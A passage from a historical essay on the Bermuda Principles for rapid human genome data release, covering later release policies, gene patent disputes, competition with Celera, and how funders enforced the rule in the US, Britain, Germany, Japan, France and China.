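Daily release meant that a group with better software and no sequencing machines to run could publish an analysis before the centre that had produced the data, a problem Celera had avoided. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) lists five aims behind genome release rules, including protecting the data producers' chance to publish first. Of the five, this aim conflicts most directly with rapid release.

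NHGRI first responded by giving researchers earlier access to data but making them wait longer to publish some analyses. When it extended the release rule to shotgun data in December 2000, it told centres to deposit their raw reads every week and, in return, let them attach a statement reserving the first publication. According to NHGRI (2003), others could use the data for any purpose except publishing a complete assembly or another large-scale analysis before the producers did. A biologist could therefore publish a paper about a gene found in the reads, but had to let the centre publish first on the whole genome.

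Few people paid attention to the reservation until early 2002, when scientists began to argue about whether data in a public database should carry any limits. Around the same time, one sequencer publicly protested that others had used his own data to publish before he did.

### Fort Lauderdale, 2003

The Wellcome Trust gathered about 40 people in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to settle the matter. They included sequencers, data users, database staff and journal editors. Their report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003), introduced the idea of a community resource project, one whose main purpose is to create data or materials for other scientists to use. The attendees wanted such projects to release all their data immediately, whether or not it was DNA sequence.

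They divided the work of protecting producers among three groups:

- Funders should require free release and pay producers to analyse their own data as well as generate it.
- Producers should publish a description of the project at the start, setting out which analyses they planned, so that others knew what to leave alone and had something to cite.
- Users should cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing first.

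The last of these was voluntary. The report said that "there should be no restrictions on the use of the data", and that producers should accept occasional breaches of etiquette as "a necessary risk". The following month, NHGRI proposed on the same grounds to drop its reservation of first publication. This would return rights latency to zero and replace the reservation with etiquette.

The attendees at Fort Lauderdale asked the users to hold back, reversing the custom of the worm mappers, who had held back themselves. The change makes sense because by 2003 the centre that sequenced a genome was the one at risk, as many outsiders could analyse the genome equally well.

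Amann, Baichoo and colleagues argue in *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019) that the report's compromise contradicts itself, because it tells producers to release data without restriction but tells users that producers have a legitimate interest in publishing it. I don't think this is a logical contradiction, since a person can have a legitimate interest without a right to enforce it.

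Still, the wording let producers claim more than the attendees had offered, and Amann and colleagues describe how they did so. Some consortia released their data publicly but barred others from analysing it before they did. Some scientists expected outsiders to ask permission to use public data, and a few wanted to keep that control even after publishing their own papers.

### Toronto, 2009

Participants in a workshop in Toronto in May 2009 recommended that data producers publish a citable statement of their plans, often called a marker paper, ideally before generating most of the data. Producers could ask to reserve global analyses, meaning those of the whole data set, for a protected period that should ideally end within a year, but they should not reserve other analyses. Anyone could publish work outside the producers' plans at any time. If other researchers' work overlapped with those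 plans, the participants hoped that the two groups would talk and perhaps publish together.

They also narrowed the range of projects that should have to release data early, saying funders should require early release for large reference collections that many scientists would use. A laboratory testing its own hypothesis could wait until it published, as under the old journal norm.

Release rules can give data producers a grace period before or after their data is released. ENCODE, an NHGRI project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, released its data and asked users not to publish or present results from it for nine months, according to *Controlling new knowledge*. MalariaGEN, a network studying the genetics of malaria, allowed its researchers to withhold data for up to nine months. *Ethical Data Release in Genome-Wide Association Studies in Developing Countries* explains that scientists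 in poorer countries might otherwise lose the first analysis to better-equipped groups in richer ones. MalariaGEN's rule delayed outsiders more than ENCODE's, which let users start work immediately, but it did not rely on outsiders to honour a request.

### Whether courtesy held

It seems to have mostly held. The Toronto participants reported that outsiders had published many papers from early data, and that these had rarely affected the producers' later papers. Many participants ran or funded such projects, so they would have heard complaints, but they also had reason to present early release as a success. Nobody appears to have counted the cases systematically.

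The *Usage policy* of MusaBase, a working biological database, still asks users to follow the etiquette of letting producers publish the first global analysis. ENCODE, however, later dropped its nine-month moratorium. Amann and colleagues, who included both data producers and data users, wanted everyone to do the same and to reward producers through better citation and promotion instead. By 2019 they were complaining far more about producers who restricted public data than about users who took advantage of it.

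## How competition with private firms shaped the rule

Private firms affected the Bermuda Principles through two contests. The first, over patents on short fragments of genes, began in 1991 and gave the HGP's leaders a reason to want DNA sequence in public quickly. The second began in May 1998, when the rule was two years old and Celera's founders announced that they would sequence the whole genome. In the dispute over gene fragments, the NIH applied for the patents and a drug company paid for public release, although people tend to remember both contests as a struggle between open public science and closed private science.

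### Patents on gene fragments

A cell copies the genes it is using into messenger RNA. A laboratory can turn that RNA back into DNA and read a few hundred bases from one end. The result, an expressed sequence tag (EST), is long enough to identify a gene but usually doesn't show what the gene does. In June 1991, when scientists knew fewer than 2,000 human genes, Craig Venter's laboratory at the NIH published a method for producing ESTs in bulk. In *The Human Genome Project* (1998), the House Committee on Science's record of a hearing on Celera's plans, Venter testified that the method had achieved more in a few months than many years of earlier work.

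The NIH applied for patents on Venter's ESTs. Its director, Bernadine Healy, defended the decision by citing the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which encourages institutions to patent government-funded research so that companies will develop it. Eisenberg explains the worry that publishing the ESTs first would make later patents impossible and prevent the NIH from fulfilling the Act's purpose.

Opponents worried about who would control the genes. Suppose a company reads 300 bases of an unknown gene and patents them. Five years later, a university discovers that the gene causes a disease. If the patent covers the whole gene, the university may need the company's permission to develop a test, although the company contributed only a short, machine-read sequence.

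James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome programme, opposed the applications. According to Donohue and Love in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, Healy fired him in 1992 over the patents and several other disagreements. They quote Elke Jordan, then the programme's deputy director, who recalled that Healy could have ended the HGP at that point but didn't. The patent office rejected the NIH's initial application, and the NIH chose not to appeal.

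Venter left the NIH the same year and founded TIGR with venture capital. Companies such as Incyte and Human Genome Sciences were soon building private databases of ESTs and selling access to them. TIGR worked with Human Genome Sciences until June 1997. Venter told Congress that TIGR ended the arrangement, giving up $38 million, mainly because the two disagreed about releasing data. He said TIGR made a record deposit of DNA sequence in the public domain the next day.

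### Why a drug company paid for openness

In 1994 the drug company Merck began paying Washington University in St. Louis to produce ESTs and put them in public databases without proprietary restrictions. This was the Merck Gene Index. The work took place at the university's sequencing centre, which Robert Waterston ran. Hillier, Lennon and colleagues, in *Generation and analysis of 280,000 human expressed sequence tags*, reported 319,311 reads from the two ends of 194,031 pieces of copied DNA. BioWorld later gave a total of 366,592 sequences representing 50,605 genes. (The second figure was far too high. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the index must have counted separate fragments of many genes as different genes.)

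Merck sold medicines and expected to profit from discoveries others made with the data. Eisenberg suggests that such a company would rather have universities do the basic biology with public money than pay for it all itself. Free data helps universities do this research, because a university laboratory may not be able to afford a subscription, and even if it can, negotiating a licence takes time.

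Merck was also behind, as at least two firms already had much larger private collections of ESTs. Publishing these gene fragments might create prior art against those firms' later claims to the full genes, so a company with little chance of winning the race for patents could still try to block its rivals' patents. Eisenberg observes that the companies praising the public domain were often the ones losing the race. By 2000, she thought Merck's attempt to block patents on full-length genes would probably fail, though the ESTs were still useful to researchers.

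Waterston's laboratory was already releasing human sequence quickly, with funding from a private company, before he and Sulston proposed the Bermuda rule. That experience may have made the rule look more practical. But the idea of daily release came from worm biology, and the two men were moving toward it for worm DNA too, where patents were much less of a concern.

### How far daily release prevented patents

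Daily release discouraged patents in two ways. It created prior art against outsiders, and it left the HGP's own scientists almost no time to prepare an application before their data became public. The second effect mattered because the Bayh–Dole Act gave the NIH no general power to forbid its grantees to seek patents, as Francis Collins explained at the 1998 hearing. The NIH could, however, insist on early deposit, which had much of the same effect. "They just don't have time," Collins told the committee, adding that as far as the agency knew, none of the genome centres was filing.

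The rule's effect on outsiders is harder to judge. Eisenberg doubted in 2000 that publishing raw genomic sequence would stop anyone from patenting genes later found within it, at least under US law. Maxson Jones and colleagues, writing with hindsight, credit the Principles with preventing patents on genes of unknown function. Both could be partly right, because the US patent office was also tightening its guidelines. Venter said in June 2000 that the office had raised its standards, and he welcomed the change. Some of the patents that never appeared might therefore have failed even without the Principles. Patents on genes of known function remained possible either way, as Collins told the committee.

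Fast release can even help a rival get a patent. In an example from Eisenberg, a university and a company each sequence different parts of the same gene, and the law protects whole genes better than fragments. If the university posts its part at once, the company can use it to complete the gene and apply for a patent that it could not have sought alone. The university cannot do the same, because the company keeps its data private.

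The SNP Consortium tried to avoid this problem. The Wellcome Trust and ten drug companies launched it in April 1999 to find single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's by a single base. The Trust contributed $14 million and each company $3 million. The consortium wanted the SNPs to be free for everyone, but it did not publish them immediately. It first filed patent applications, which it planned to convert into US statutory invention registrations. These give the holder no right to exclude anyone, but they count as prior art from the day of filing, even if the public sees them only months later. This let the consortium block later patents without telling its competitors what it had found. It planned to release mapped SNPs every quarter, about three months after discovering them.

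Three HGP laboratories did the work, including those of Sulston and Waterston. Sulston (2002), in *Playing Politics*, a chapter of his memoir, sees no conflict with the principles they followed for sequencing. The consortium gave its data to members and non-members at the same time, so the delay gave no paying company a head start. The arrangement still undermines the claim that preventing patents required daily release. An organisation that mainly wanted to prevent patents would establish an early date and delay release. The HGP released its data daily, even though this helped its rivals, because it also wanted scientists to have the sequence as soon as possible.

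### Celera's announcement

Collins and Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, met Venter on 8 May 1998 and learned the details of the new company's plan. At a press conference three days later, Venter suggested that the HGP might leave the human genome to the company and sequence the mouse instead. He repeated the suggestion to the heads of the public laboratories at a meeting in Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Sulston (2002) recalls in the memoir's chapter *Rivals* that Watson compared the plan to Germany's invasion of Poland and demanded to know whether Collins would be Churchill or Chamberlain.

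HGP leaders doubted that the company could make money while keeping its promises to release data quarterly and limit its patenting, since Incyte and Human Genome Sciences were already claiming far more genes. Sulston writes that the risk of private interests gaining control of the sequence made it "more important than ever" to release the sequence as fast as possible.

In 1996 Sulston and Waterston defended early release mainly as a way to coordinate laboratories and catch mistakes. By February 1999, when the HGP was deciding whether to concentrate on a rough draft, the threat from Celera had given Sulston a new reason to release data early. He favoured the draft partly because unfinished sequence would help biologists, but more because publishing it would make the sequence itself unpatentable. The HGP chose the draft, which brought forward the public timetable. Its main product for the next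 year was therefore unfinished sequence, the release of which was the most disputed part of the Bermuda rule.

### The House hearing of June 1998

On 17 June 1998 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science asked how the company's plan should affect the government's Human Genome Project, which had cost $1.9 billion by then and was due to finish in 2005. Seachrist reported that the subcommittee was exploring whether the project had become redundant.

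In *Testimony on "The Human Genome Project"*, Collins (1998) said the company's project differed from the HGP in quality and access. The company's sequence would probably have tens of thousands of gaps that the company did not plan to fill. The company would release data quarterly, while the HGP released it daily, and Collins said "any delay can result in wasted effort in research". Collins called quarterly release commendable but weaker than the international standard, and reported concerns that business pressure might lead the company to release less.

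Collins developed this last point when members asked questions. He said he did not doubt Venter's sincerity, but that a company's managers, shareholders or business needs could change. A strong public project was therefore "the best insurance that the data is made publicly accessible". This was a better argument than the comparison between a one-day and a three-month delay. Collins did not show how much effort a three-month delay would waste, whereas the HGP would have provided this insurance even if it had posted its data once a week.

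Venter replied in writing that his company had no obligation to meet the public project's standards. He thought quarterly release was very appropriate compared with the practice of most commercial firms, which kept their human sequence private. He also argued that his company would "make the human genome unpatentable" by publishing the sequence, the same prior-art argument that the HGP's defenders made for daily release. Venter planned to patent a limited number of genes after his company had worked out what they did.

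Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the Bermuda meeting, also testified. He warned about "reach-through" agreements, in which a company gives academics access to its data in return for a claim on what they discover with it. He said most scientists wanted genome sequence without such hidden conditions. Olson had objected in 1996 to the speed of release, but he agreed with Sulston and Waterston that scientists should be free to use the data. Venter told the committee that his company would not ask for reach-through rights.

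Daily release helped Collins explain why the government should continue work that a company had offered to do for free, but it probably did not save the HGP's budget at this hearing. Much of the discussion concerned gaps and accuracy. Venter himself asked Congress to increase the budget, and the chairman closed by saying he doubted Congress would cut it.

Some of his caution proved justified. In October 1999 Celera announced that it had filed provisional patent applications on 6,500 genes. The company said it would eventually pursue only 200 to 300 of them, but 6,500 was far more than it had mentioned at its launch. By the following spring Celera had also abandoned quarterly release.

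### Two proposals to restrict the public data

Celera could download the HGP's sequence every day, combine it with its own and sell the result. This led people on the public side to consider two changes to the rule in late 1999.

At a meeting on 29 December about a joint project, according to Sulston, Celera's team wanted the HGP to stop producing and releasing its own data once the two sides together had enough for a complete draft. Celera also wanted to control the combined database and bar other companies from using it commercially for three to five years. Sulston had never wanted an agreement with Celera, but Collins, the head of the American programme, was willing to bargain over rights of use and would consider a restriction of six months to a year. The talks failed.

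The other proposal came from Tim Hubbard, who led sequence analysis at Sulston's laboratory. He borrowed the idea from free software, where a licence can allow anyone to copy and change a program on condition that they pass it on under the same terms. Hubbard's plan would have let anyone use the HGP's data, including to develop products, but barred them from adding new restrictions when redistributing it. A lawyer at the Wellcome Trust drafted a licence.

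Staff at the public databases strongly opposed the plan. They had spent decades establishing that anyone could use deposited data without conditions, and they feared that other depositors would start adding conditions. They also pointed out that scientists abroad had fought their own governments to get the Bermuda rule accepted and would feel betrayed. Besides, Incyte had sold databases containing public data for years without protest. Competition with Celera had made the licence tempting to Sulston, but he came to agree with the critics, partly because unconditional access was the HGP's "biggest selling point" against Celera.

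### The statement of March 2000

On 14 March 2000, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said in a joint statement that raw data on the human genome "should be made freely available to scientists everywhere". They praised the HGP's scientists for releasing it rapidly and encouraged other scientists to do the same. They did not mention a 24-hour deadline, and the statement had no legal force. They also said that patents on gene-based inventions would play an important role in developing new medicines.

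The Wellcome Trust had started lobbying for such a statement more than a year earlier. The statement happened to come out during a public quarrel, about a week after the Trust leaked a letter describing the failed talks with Celera.

Investors misunderstood the two leaders' statement because CBS Radio News, after an early White House briefing, wrongly reported that they had agreed to ban patents on individual genes. According to Sulston, ten biotechnology companies lost $30 billion in value that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 200 points, the second-largest fall in its history. Collins and Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, corrected the report at lunchtime. The Nasdaq recovered almost at once, but shares in companies such as Celera and Incyte stayed lower for some time.

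The false report can't explain all of this. Technology shares were already extremely high and unstable, and Celera's had risen from about $40 in the autumn to $258 in January. Still, the mistake shows how easily people confused a policy of publishing sequence with a policy against patents. Investors who believed the report thought the two governments had abolished gene patents. The governments had actually endorsed free access to raw data while also supporting patents on inventions based on it.

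### Public hero and private villain

By 2000 Sulston described the contest in openly moral terms. In his memoir he complains that journalists wrote about who was winning and hardly ever mentioned that "one bunch of people" was working for humankind and another for personal gain. He thought Celera's press releases misled the public, and some did. In January 2000, for example, the company announced that it had 90 percent of the genome by combining its own data with the HGP's. Celera's own reads were too sparse to assemble, while the public data covered about half the genome in a much more usable form.

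The moral version made the rule easy to explain to a television audience, but it left out most of the reasons scientists had given for it in 1996, such as coordinating laboratories and finding errors, which a company might also want to do. It also left out Merck and the members of the SNP Consortium, who paid for public data because it suited their businesses. And it didn't fit the US government, which reportedly held more patents on DNA sequences than any private firm, according to Eisenberg. She argued that people would learn more about genome policy by studying what each institution stood to gain than by appealing to ethics.

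Celera did not always act like a closed private firm either. It sequenced the fruit fly with Gerald Rubin, a publicly funded scientist at Berkeley, and put the data in the public databases without restrictions when the work was published. Sulston acknowledges that this work was very valuable but adds that Rubin had to hold the company to the agreement. At one point a public database's website carried a notice forbidding redistribution, which came down within two days after Rubin intervened.

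Donohue and Love argue more broadly against the story of a public hero and a sinister private company, citing documents in NHGRI's archive that describe significant efforts by the two projects to work together. Donohue was the institute's historian for more than a decade and helped set up the archive, so he knows the material unusually well. But the archive belongs to one of the parties, and records kept by NHGRI staff would naturally show how hard they tried to cooperate. Sulston, whose memoir is another source, distrusted the company from the start.

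The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Sulston also describes months of negotiation, and says that Eric Lander exchanged emails with Venter in the hope of getting Celera's data into the public domain. These efforts are good evidence that the two sides weren't simply enemies and that not everyone on the public side wanted a fight, but they don't show that the two projects had similar release policies. The talks broke down largely over who would control the combined data and whether competitors could resell it, which were real differences whatever anyone's motives.

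### What rivalry changed

Daily release was already the practice in St. Louis before the Bermuda meeting, and it was the funders' formal policy before Celera existed, so competition did not produce the daily interval. But worries about patents on gene fragments probably led the HGP's leaders to add patent prevention to the case for early release, and may also have made a short deadline easier to accept in 1996.

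Celera's arrival strengthened the HGP's commitment to releasing data without conditions. Before 1998, the HGP had given up fairly little to keep that commitment. Once a well-funded competitor was using the public data every day, keeping the commitment meant turning down both a deal with Celera and a licence that would have stopped companies from restricting others' use of the data.

Competition with Celera also made the delay before data release seem more important than it was. Comparing the public project's 24 hours with Celera's three months was a simple way to distinguish the two, and Collins did so within weeks of Celera's launch. Yet Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories were soon working for a consortium that released its data quarterly, and Sulston did not object. His main complaint about Celera was that it wanted to decide who could use the sequence and on what terms.

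## How the rule was enforced

The scientists who met in Bermuda in February 1996 agreed to an aspiration by a show of hands. A centre that ignored it risked little more than its colleagues' disapproval. A grant condition has more force because the funder can stop the money, but it binds only grant recipients. A law would have bound every sequencing laboratory in a country, including private ones, but the Bermuda Principles never became law anywhere, and their force depended on who funded the sequencing.

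| Date | Who adopted the rule | Its force |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | About 50 scientists and officials, as individuals | Aspiration |
| April 1996 | NHGRI, for six pilot centres | Grant condition, with no fixed deadline |
| 1996 | Wellcome Trust | Grant condition for human sequencing |
| April 1997 | NHGRI, for its large-scale centres | Funder's policy: 24 hours for assemblies of 2 kb or more |
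| From 1997 | Genoscope, the French national centre | The centre's own practice |
| By early 1998 | German research ministry | Exemption of its sequencing groups from a slower national rule |
| By early 1998 | US Department of Energy | Compliance without a formal policy |
| 1998 | Japanese science agency | Unwritten permission |
| 1999 | Chinese funders | Condition of joining the HGP |

### From a vote to a grant condition

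Francis Collins told Maxson Jones and colleagues that most people in the room had no authority to decide for "whoever it was … actually pulling the strings". Collins himself had much of that authority at the NIH, and he had a grant condition in place six weeks after the meeting. In a policy dated 9 April 1996, NHGRI (1996) made rapid release to public databases "a condition of the award" for six American centres that were about to start pilot projects in human sequencing. The condition applied to groups led by two of the rule's best-known critics. Maynard Olson's group at the University of Washington received $1 million for the first year, and Mark Adams's group at TIGR received $3.2 million.

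When NHGRI announced the grants in 1996, it was encouraging centres to release preliminary sequence "within a few days or weeks of its discovery", according to its press release *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA*. The condition did not mention 24 hours, a deadline NHGRI adopted in April 1997.

The next round of grants gave the institute more leverage. NHGRI's *Research Network for Large-Scale Sequencing of the Human Genome* (1998), a call for applications issued that January, offered about $60 million a year to only three to five large centres. The six pilot centres had shared just over $18 million in their first year. Applicants had to describe how they would meet the 24-hour deadline. After the first year, NHGRI would set each centre's funding by comparing its progress with the others'.

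In the same call, NHGRI still cited the old guideline of release within six months for finished sequence and maps, but now counted the six months from when a centre had verified the data. The institute therefore set its tightest deadline for the least reliable data, even though the Bermuda text called for immediate release of finished sequence too.

Patents were harder to control, because the Bayh–Dole Act let grantees keep the rights to their inventions. NHGRI worked around this in its 1996 policy by stating its opinion that raw sequence was "an inappropriate material for patent filing" and saying it would monitor what grantees filed. This was fairly easy, because grantees' institutions already had to disclose inventions to the funding agency. If voluntary restraint failed, the NIH would consider declaring an "exceptional circumstance", which would let it restrict patent rights under future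 grants.

The NIH never made that declaration. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that grantees seem to have voluntarily avoided patenting raw sequence, although several centres were searching for genes. Their restraint is weak evidence that the threat worked, because such patents were unpopular with the scientists and of doubtful value.

The Wellcome Trust adopted the Principles as a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. Its leaders had asked how the policy would work, but the risk that someone else would patent the data persuaded them. The condition was a small burden for the Trust's main sequencing laboratory, Sulston's Sanger Centre, whose staff were already the rule's strongest supporters.

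### Two funders, or three

Maxson Jones and colleagues think the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which paid for about 90 percent of the human sequencing, could have sequenced the whole genome without partners. *Moving beyond Bermuda* (Cook-Deegan and McGuire, 2017) attributes over 90 percent of the initial sequencing to these two funders and the US Department of Energy. The percentages are similar, but the two accounts suggest that different groups of funders enforced the rule.

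The Department of Energy was a reluctant enforcer. Aristides Patrinos, who ran its genome programme, was sceptical of nightly release and later said the Principles had sounded "like a declaration of war" on groups whose governments took a different view. His department was nevertheless trying to hold its investigators to the strictest reading of the rule by the 1997 meeting, and it was complying by 1998, though it never issued a formal policy. Patrinos recalled that if the department had protested, the NIH "could have very easily ignored us". The NIH and the Trust are therefore more likely to have been the rule's real enforcers.

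### Comparing promises with results

Every year the centres reported how much sequence they had finished, and the group compared these amounts with what each centre had promised. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, called the peer pressure behind the rule "punishment by public humiliation". All 13 centres in the comparison for the year to February 1998 missed their targets. The figures below, in millions of bases, cover seven of those centres and come from the meeting report released by the National Human Genome Research Institute.

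| Centre | Promised for the year | Finished in the year | Finished to date | In public databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington University | 24 | 19.7 | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| Whitehead Institute | 20 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Joint Genome Institute | 20 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| TIGR | 11 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University of Washington | 6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jena, Germany | 6 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| University of Tokyo | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

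The last two columns are a rough test of compliance, since centres were supposed to submit finished sequence immediately. Together, the 13 centres had yet to deposit about 7 percent of their finished sequence. Olson's and Adams's groups had deposited all of theirs, despite their objections to the rule. The Joint Genome Institute had yet to deposit about a quarter, and the University of Tokyo more than 40 percent.

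These figures do not measure compliance with the 24-hour deadline, which applied to unfinished assemblies. Anyone could see when a centre had posted an assembly, but outsiders could not easily tell when the centre had produced it. A centre that withheld its assemblies for three weeks could look much like one whose machines had broken down. Cook-Deegan and McGuire write that compliance "could not be closely monitored and was never fully enforced".

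The centres had a reason to release data even if nobody would have caught them withholding it. Robert Waterston recalled that if a centre's sequence "wasn't out there, it didn't count" toward the reference genome. The cap on claims added to this incentive from 1997, because a centre that withheld its data could claim less of the genome the following year. But the group loosened the cap in 1998.

### Why the rule cost Americans less

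Outside the United States and Britain, the rule conflicted with government policies designed to help domestic industry. Patent law made the conflict worse, because US law gave inventors a one-year grace period after they published, and many other countries had no comparable provision.

If a centre posts a gene's sequence on 1 March and one of its scientists works out what the gene does in October, the scientist can still apply for a US patent until the following March. In Germany, the centre's own posting is prior art from the day it appears, so a claim to the gene itself will probably fail. Daily release therefore gave American scientists a year to look for something worth patenting, but left German scientists almost no time.

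The advantage was partial, because an American who posted first could still get a patent at home but not in Europe. Outside the United States, the Principles endangered patents on real inventions as well as on genes of unknown function. In 1997 HUGO asked other countries to introduce a grace period, without success.

American officials had their own reason to want everyone to follow the rule. Branscomb remembered that some of the US political support for the Principles at first depended on foreign governments complying. It would have been awkward to explain to Congress why German companies could read American data the next morning while American companies waited months for German data.

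### Germany

Germany's research ministry launched its human genome programme in 1995, partly to develop new products for German drug and biotechnology companies. Critics complained that industry was not contributing, so the ministry invited eight companies, including Bayer, BASF and Schering, to form a consortium. The companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences, but not for any sequencing. In return, they got early access to the data. Laboratories could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months to negotiate licences before the public saw it.

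The ministry correctly thought this was in line with normal practice in genetics. At the second Bermuda meeting, in early 1997, other delegates objected "in the strongest possible terms". They feared that the arrangement would undermine early release in other countries and lead to duplicated sequencing. One suggested lobbying to put data release on the agenda of the G7 summit.

On 21 March, Collins and Patrinos wrote to Frank Laplace, who ran the programme at the ministry. They argued that if the restrictions continued, Germany was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project" as the rest of the world practised it. Patrinos signed the letter despite his own doubts about nightly release.

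The ministry also faced pressure from inside Germany. André Rosenthal, who led the national sequencing consortium and had once worked in Sulston's laboratory, defended daily release on German radio and television. He threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks, about $12 million, unless he could publish his data on the internet immediately. The same month, he told the Wellcome Trust that he would spend half his time running an institute funded by the drug company Schering, and promised that this would not affect his data release.

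The ministry informally suspended the companies' early access in March 1997. In May it held a meeting in Bonn to ease the dispute, but none of the main American and British figures it invited came. By the third Bermuda meeting, in early 1998, it had formally exempted the sequencing consortium from the early-access policy. The ministry's other genome laboratories stayed under that policy until 2004.

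*Nature* reported that foreign geneticists had threatened to exclude German scientists from the HGP and cut off biological materials they needed. The HGP could not also withhold its data from Germany, as some readers thought it might, because it was giving the data to everyone. It could threaten only to take away membership, with its share of the work and the credit. That threat was enough to make the ministry change its policy, which it later said it had done mainly to avoid distressing its own scientists and to keep them equal members of the research community.

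The suspension and the letter came so close together that it is hard to tell how much the letter itself achieved. Rosenthal's threat probably mattered a good deal, because a national sequencing programme needed its leading sequencer. The ministry may also have given up less than it feared, since in 2013 it could not trace any patent directly to the companies' early access.

### Japan

The Japanese science agency required its centres to send finished sequence to its own database, where it checked the data before releasing it, a process that could take up to six months. There was no firm rule for unfinished sequence, so each centre decided for itself. Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the Japanese sequencing effort, posted his group's assemblies as the Principles asked, but at least two other groups may not have done so. The agency said it was checking quality, but some delegates in Bermuda suspected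 that it was looking for genes to patent. One complained in 1998 that "we're still not sure" what it was doing with the data.

In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust wrote to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a senior figure in Japanese genomics who did not lead any of the sequencing. They complained that the agency held sequence for "an undefined period of time", although the 1997 meeting report had specified three months. They warned that the consequences for international cooperation "might well be significant", but stopped short of threatening exclusion.

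Japan settled the matter without a new policy. That October, Sakaki began leading a new sequencing programme that followed the Principles for both finished and unfinished data. Two older groups finished their grants under the original rules. Sakaki recalled that he and his colleagues could not ask the agency for a written agreement, but it allowed them to release data as members of the international consortium under what he called a "non-written agreement".

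*Nature* reported on the new programme in March 1998, the month of the letter, so Japan may have begun this change before the complaint arrived. Either way, the agency avoided backing down publicly. The arrangement also made daily release depend heavily on Sakaki staying in charge.

### France and China

The French research ministry wanted patents in return for its spending on biomedical research, and in mid-1997 officials were still considering whether to give French companies early access to data from Genoscope. Jean Weissenbach, the centre's director, had seen the reaction to the German policy and feared a similar one. Genoscope released its own human sequence under the Principles but did not impose them on its joint projects with other laboratories. Weissenbach explained, "We are not as strong as the Sanger Centre," which could dictate terms to its collaborators.

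The exception did little harm to human genome sequencing, since none of the joint projects in 1998 involved human DNA. Weissenbach never received a warning letter. He said that following the Principles had not been "a case of formal policy" and that it was easier just to follow the rules.

China joined in 1999 on condition that its two funders, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Science and Technology, complied with daily release. The HGP's leaders used membership as leverage more effectively with China than they had with Germany or Japan, because they could set the terms before China joined. Turning China away at that point would have done the HGP little harm, and they avoided a quarrel with an existing partner.

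### How often centres complied

The centres often missed the goal of daily release. In 1997 some released data only once a quarter because of technical problems, and similar difficulties continued into 1998. The official summary of the 1998 meeting described most American, British and German centres as "achieving or aspiring to" immediate release, without distinguishing those that had succeeded from those still trying.

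Olson later contrasted "this platonic world of ideal forms", in which data flowed smoothly, with the laboratory, where technicians fell ill and computers broke down. Collins complained to Congress that Celera's plan fell below the international standard, but some of the HGP's own centres had released data no faster the year before. Their quarterly releases weaken his complaint.

Maxson Jones and colleagues call the Principles "aspirational and flexible" and think this helped them survive. Cook-Deegan and McGuire also treat them as a success that nobody fully enforced, though Robert Cook-Deegan co-wrote both accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The view is plausible, because if the NIH had cut off every centre that missed the 24-hour deadline, it would have punished laboratories for broken machines and probably lost some of the capacity it needed to finish the genome.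 Flexibility also let Germany, Japan and France comply in practice without their governments renouncing policies they had defended at home.

Flexibility had drawbacks too. Centres that met the deadline could not be sure that others were meeting it, and a country could back out of an unwritten understanding without breaking any promise. Flexibility also let the stronger parties decide which failures to forgive. The HGP's leaders tolerated quarterly release when they believed a centre was struggling, but wrote a stern letter about a Japanese delay of similar length.

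The leaders seem to have cared less about the number of days than about why the data was late and who could see it before release. A centre that was slow for technical reasons gave nobody an advantage. Germany's policy gave eight companies three months of exclusive access to data, and some delegates suspected Japan of something similar. One of the reasons HUGO published for the rule was to prevent this kind of privileged position. The leaders were much less flexible about privileged access than about technical delays, at least with foreign governments, and they mostly got their way.

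None of this gave the HGP's funders any power over Celera. The company paid for its human sequencing with private money, much as the leading AI developers pay for their training runs, so the funders could not attach conditions to it. Celera did not want to join the HGP, and it could download the public data without joining. NHGRI's January 1998 call was open to companies, and any that won a grant would have had to accept the 24-hour policy. Mark Adams had worked under NHGRI's grant condition at TIGR since 1996, and he attended the third Bermuda meeting in early 1998. A few months later he was at Celera, where the rule no longer applied.

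## What open release did to competition and later research

Celera could use everything the HGP posted, but the HGP could not use Celera's data until 2001, and then only on the company's terms. This seems to have put the public side at a clear disadvantage, though some observers thought the rivalry got the genome finished sooner, and defenders of open data said open release helped later scientists.

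### What Celera took from the public data

Celera's founders had planned to read the genome ten times over in three years. *The sequence of the human genome* explains why they changed the plan. A trial run on the fruit fly had shown that their software could put the pieces in order with much less than tenfold coverage, and the HGP had sped up its own work. Celera cut its own sequencing to about five reads per position and used the HGP's assemblies in GenBank to speed up the project. Under the new plan, Celera no longer intended to make interim assemblies, so the quarterly releases never came.

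Celera sequenced human DNA from 8 September 1999 to 17 June 2000. At that pace, another five reads per position would have taken roughly nine more months. This is only a rough estimate of the time the public data saved, but Celera would probably have struggled to announce a comparable draft in June 2000 without that data.

The company was meanwhile selling the result. Its five drug-company subscribers paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, according to The Washington Times, and NIH scientists accused it of taking their data and "locking it up". Sulston called the practice a "con-job", according to *HGP diplomacy*. But the Bermuda rule allowed any use of the data, including resale.

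Celera also wanted the raw machine readings behind the worm genome, which the HGP had not posted. Gene Myers, who worked on Celera's assembly software, asked Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories for them so that he could test the program. The laboratories had always released their assembled sequence, but extracting the raw readings would have taken up a staff member's time. Venter argued that publicly funded data should be available to anyone. Sulston recalls that his side proposed exchanging the readings for Celera's assembly program and that Celera offered to pay for the extra work. Celera dropped the request once it had its own fly data.

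### How far Celera's assembly depended on the HGP

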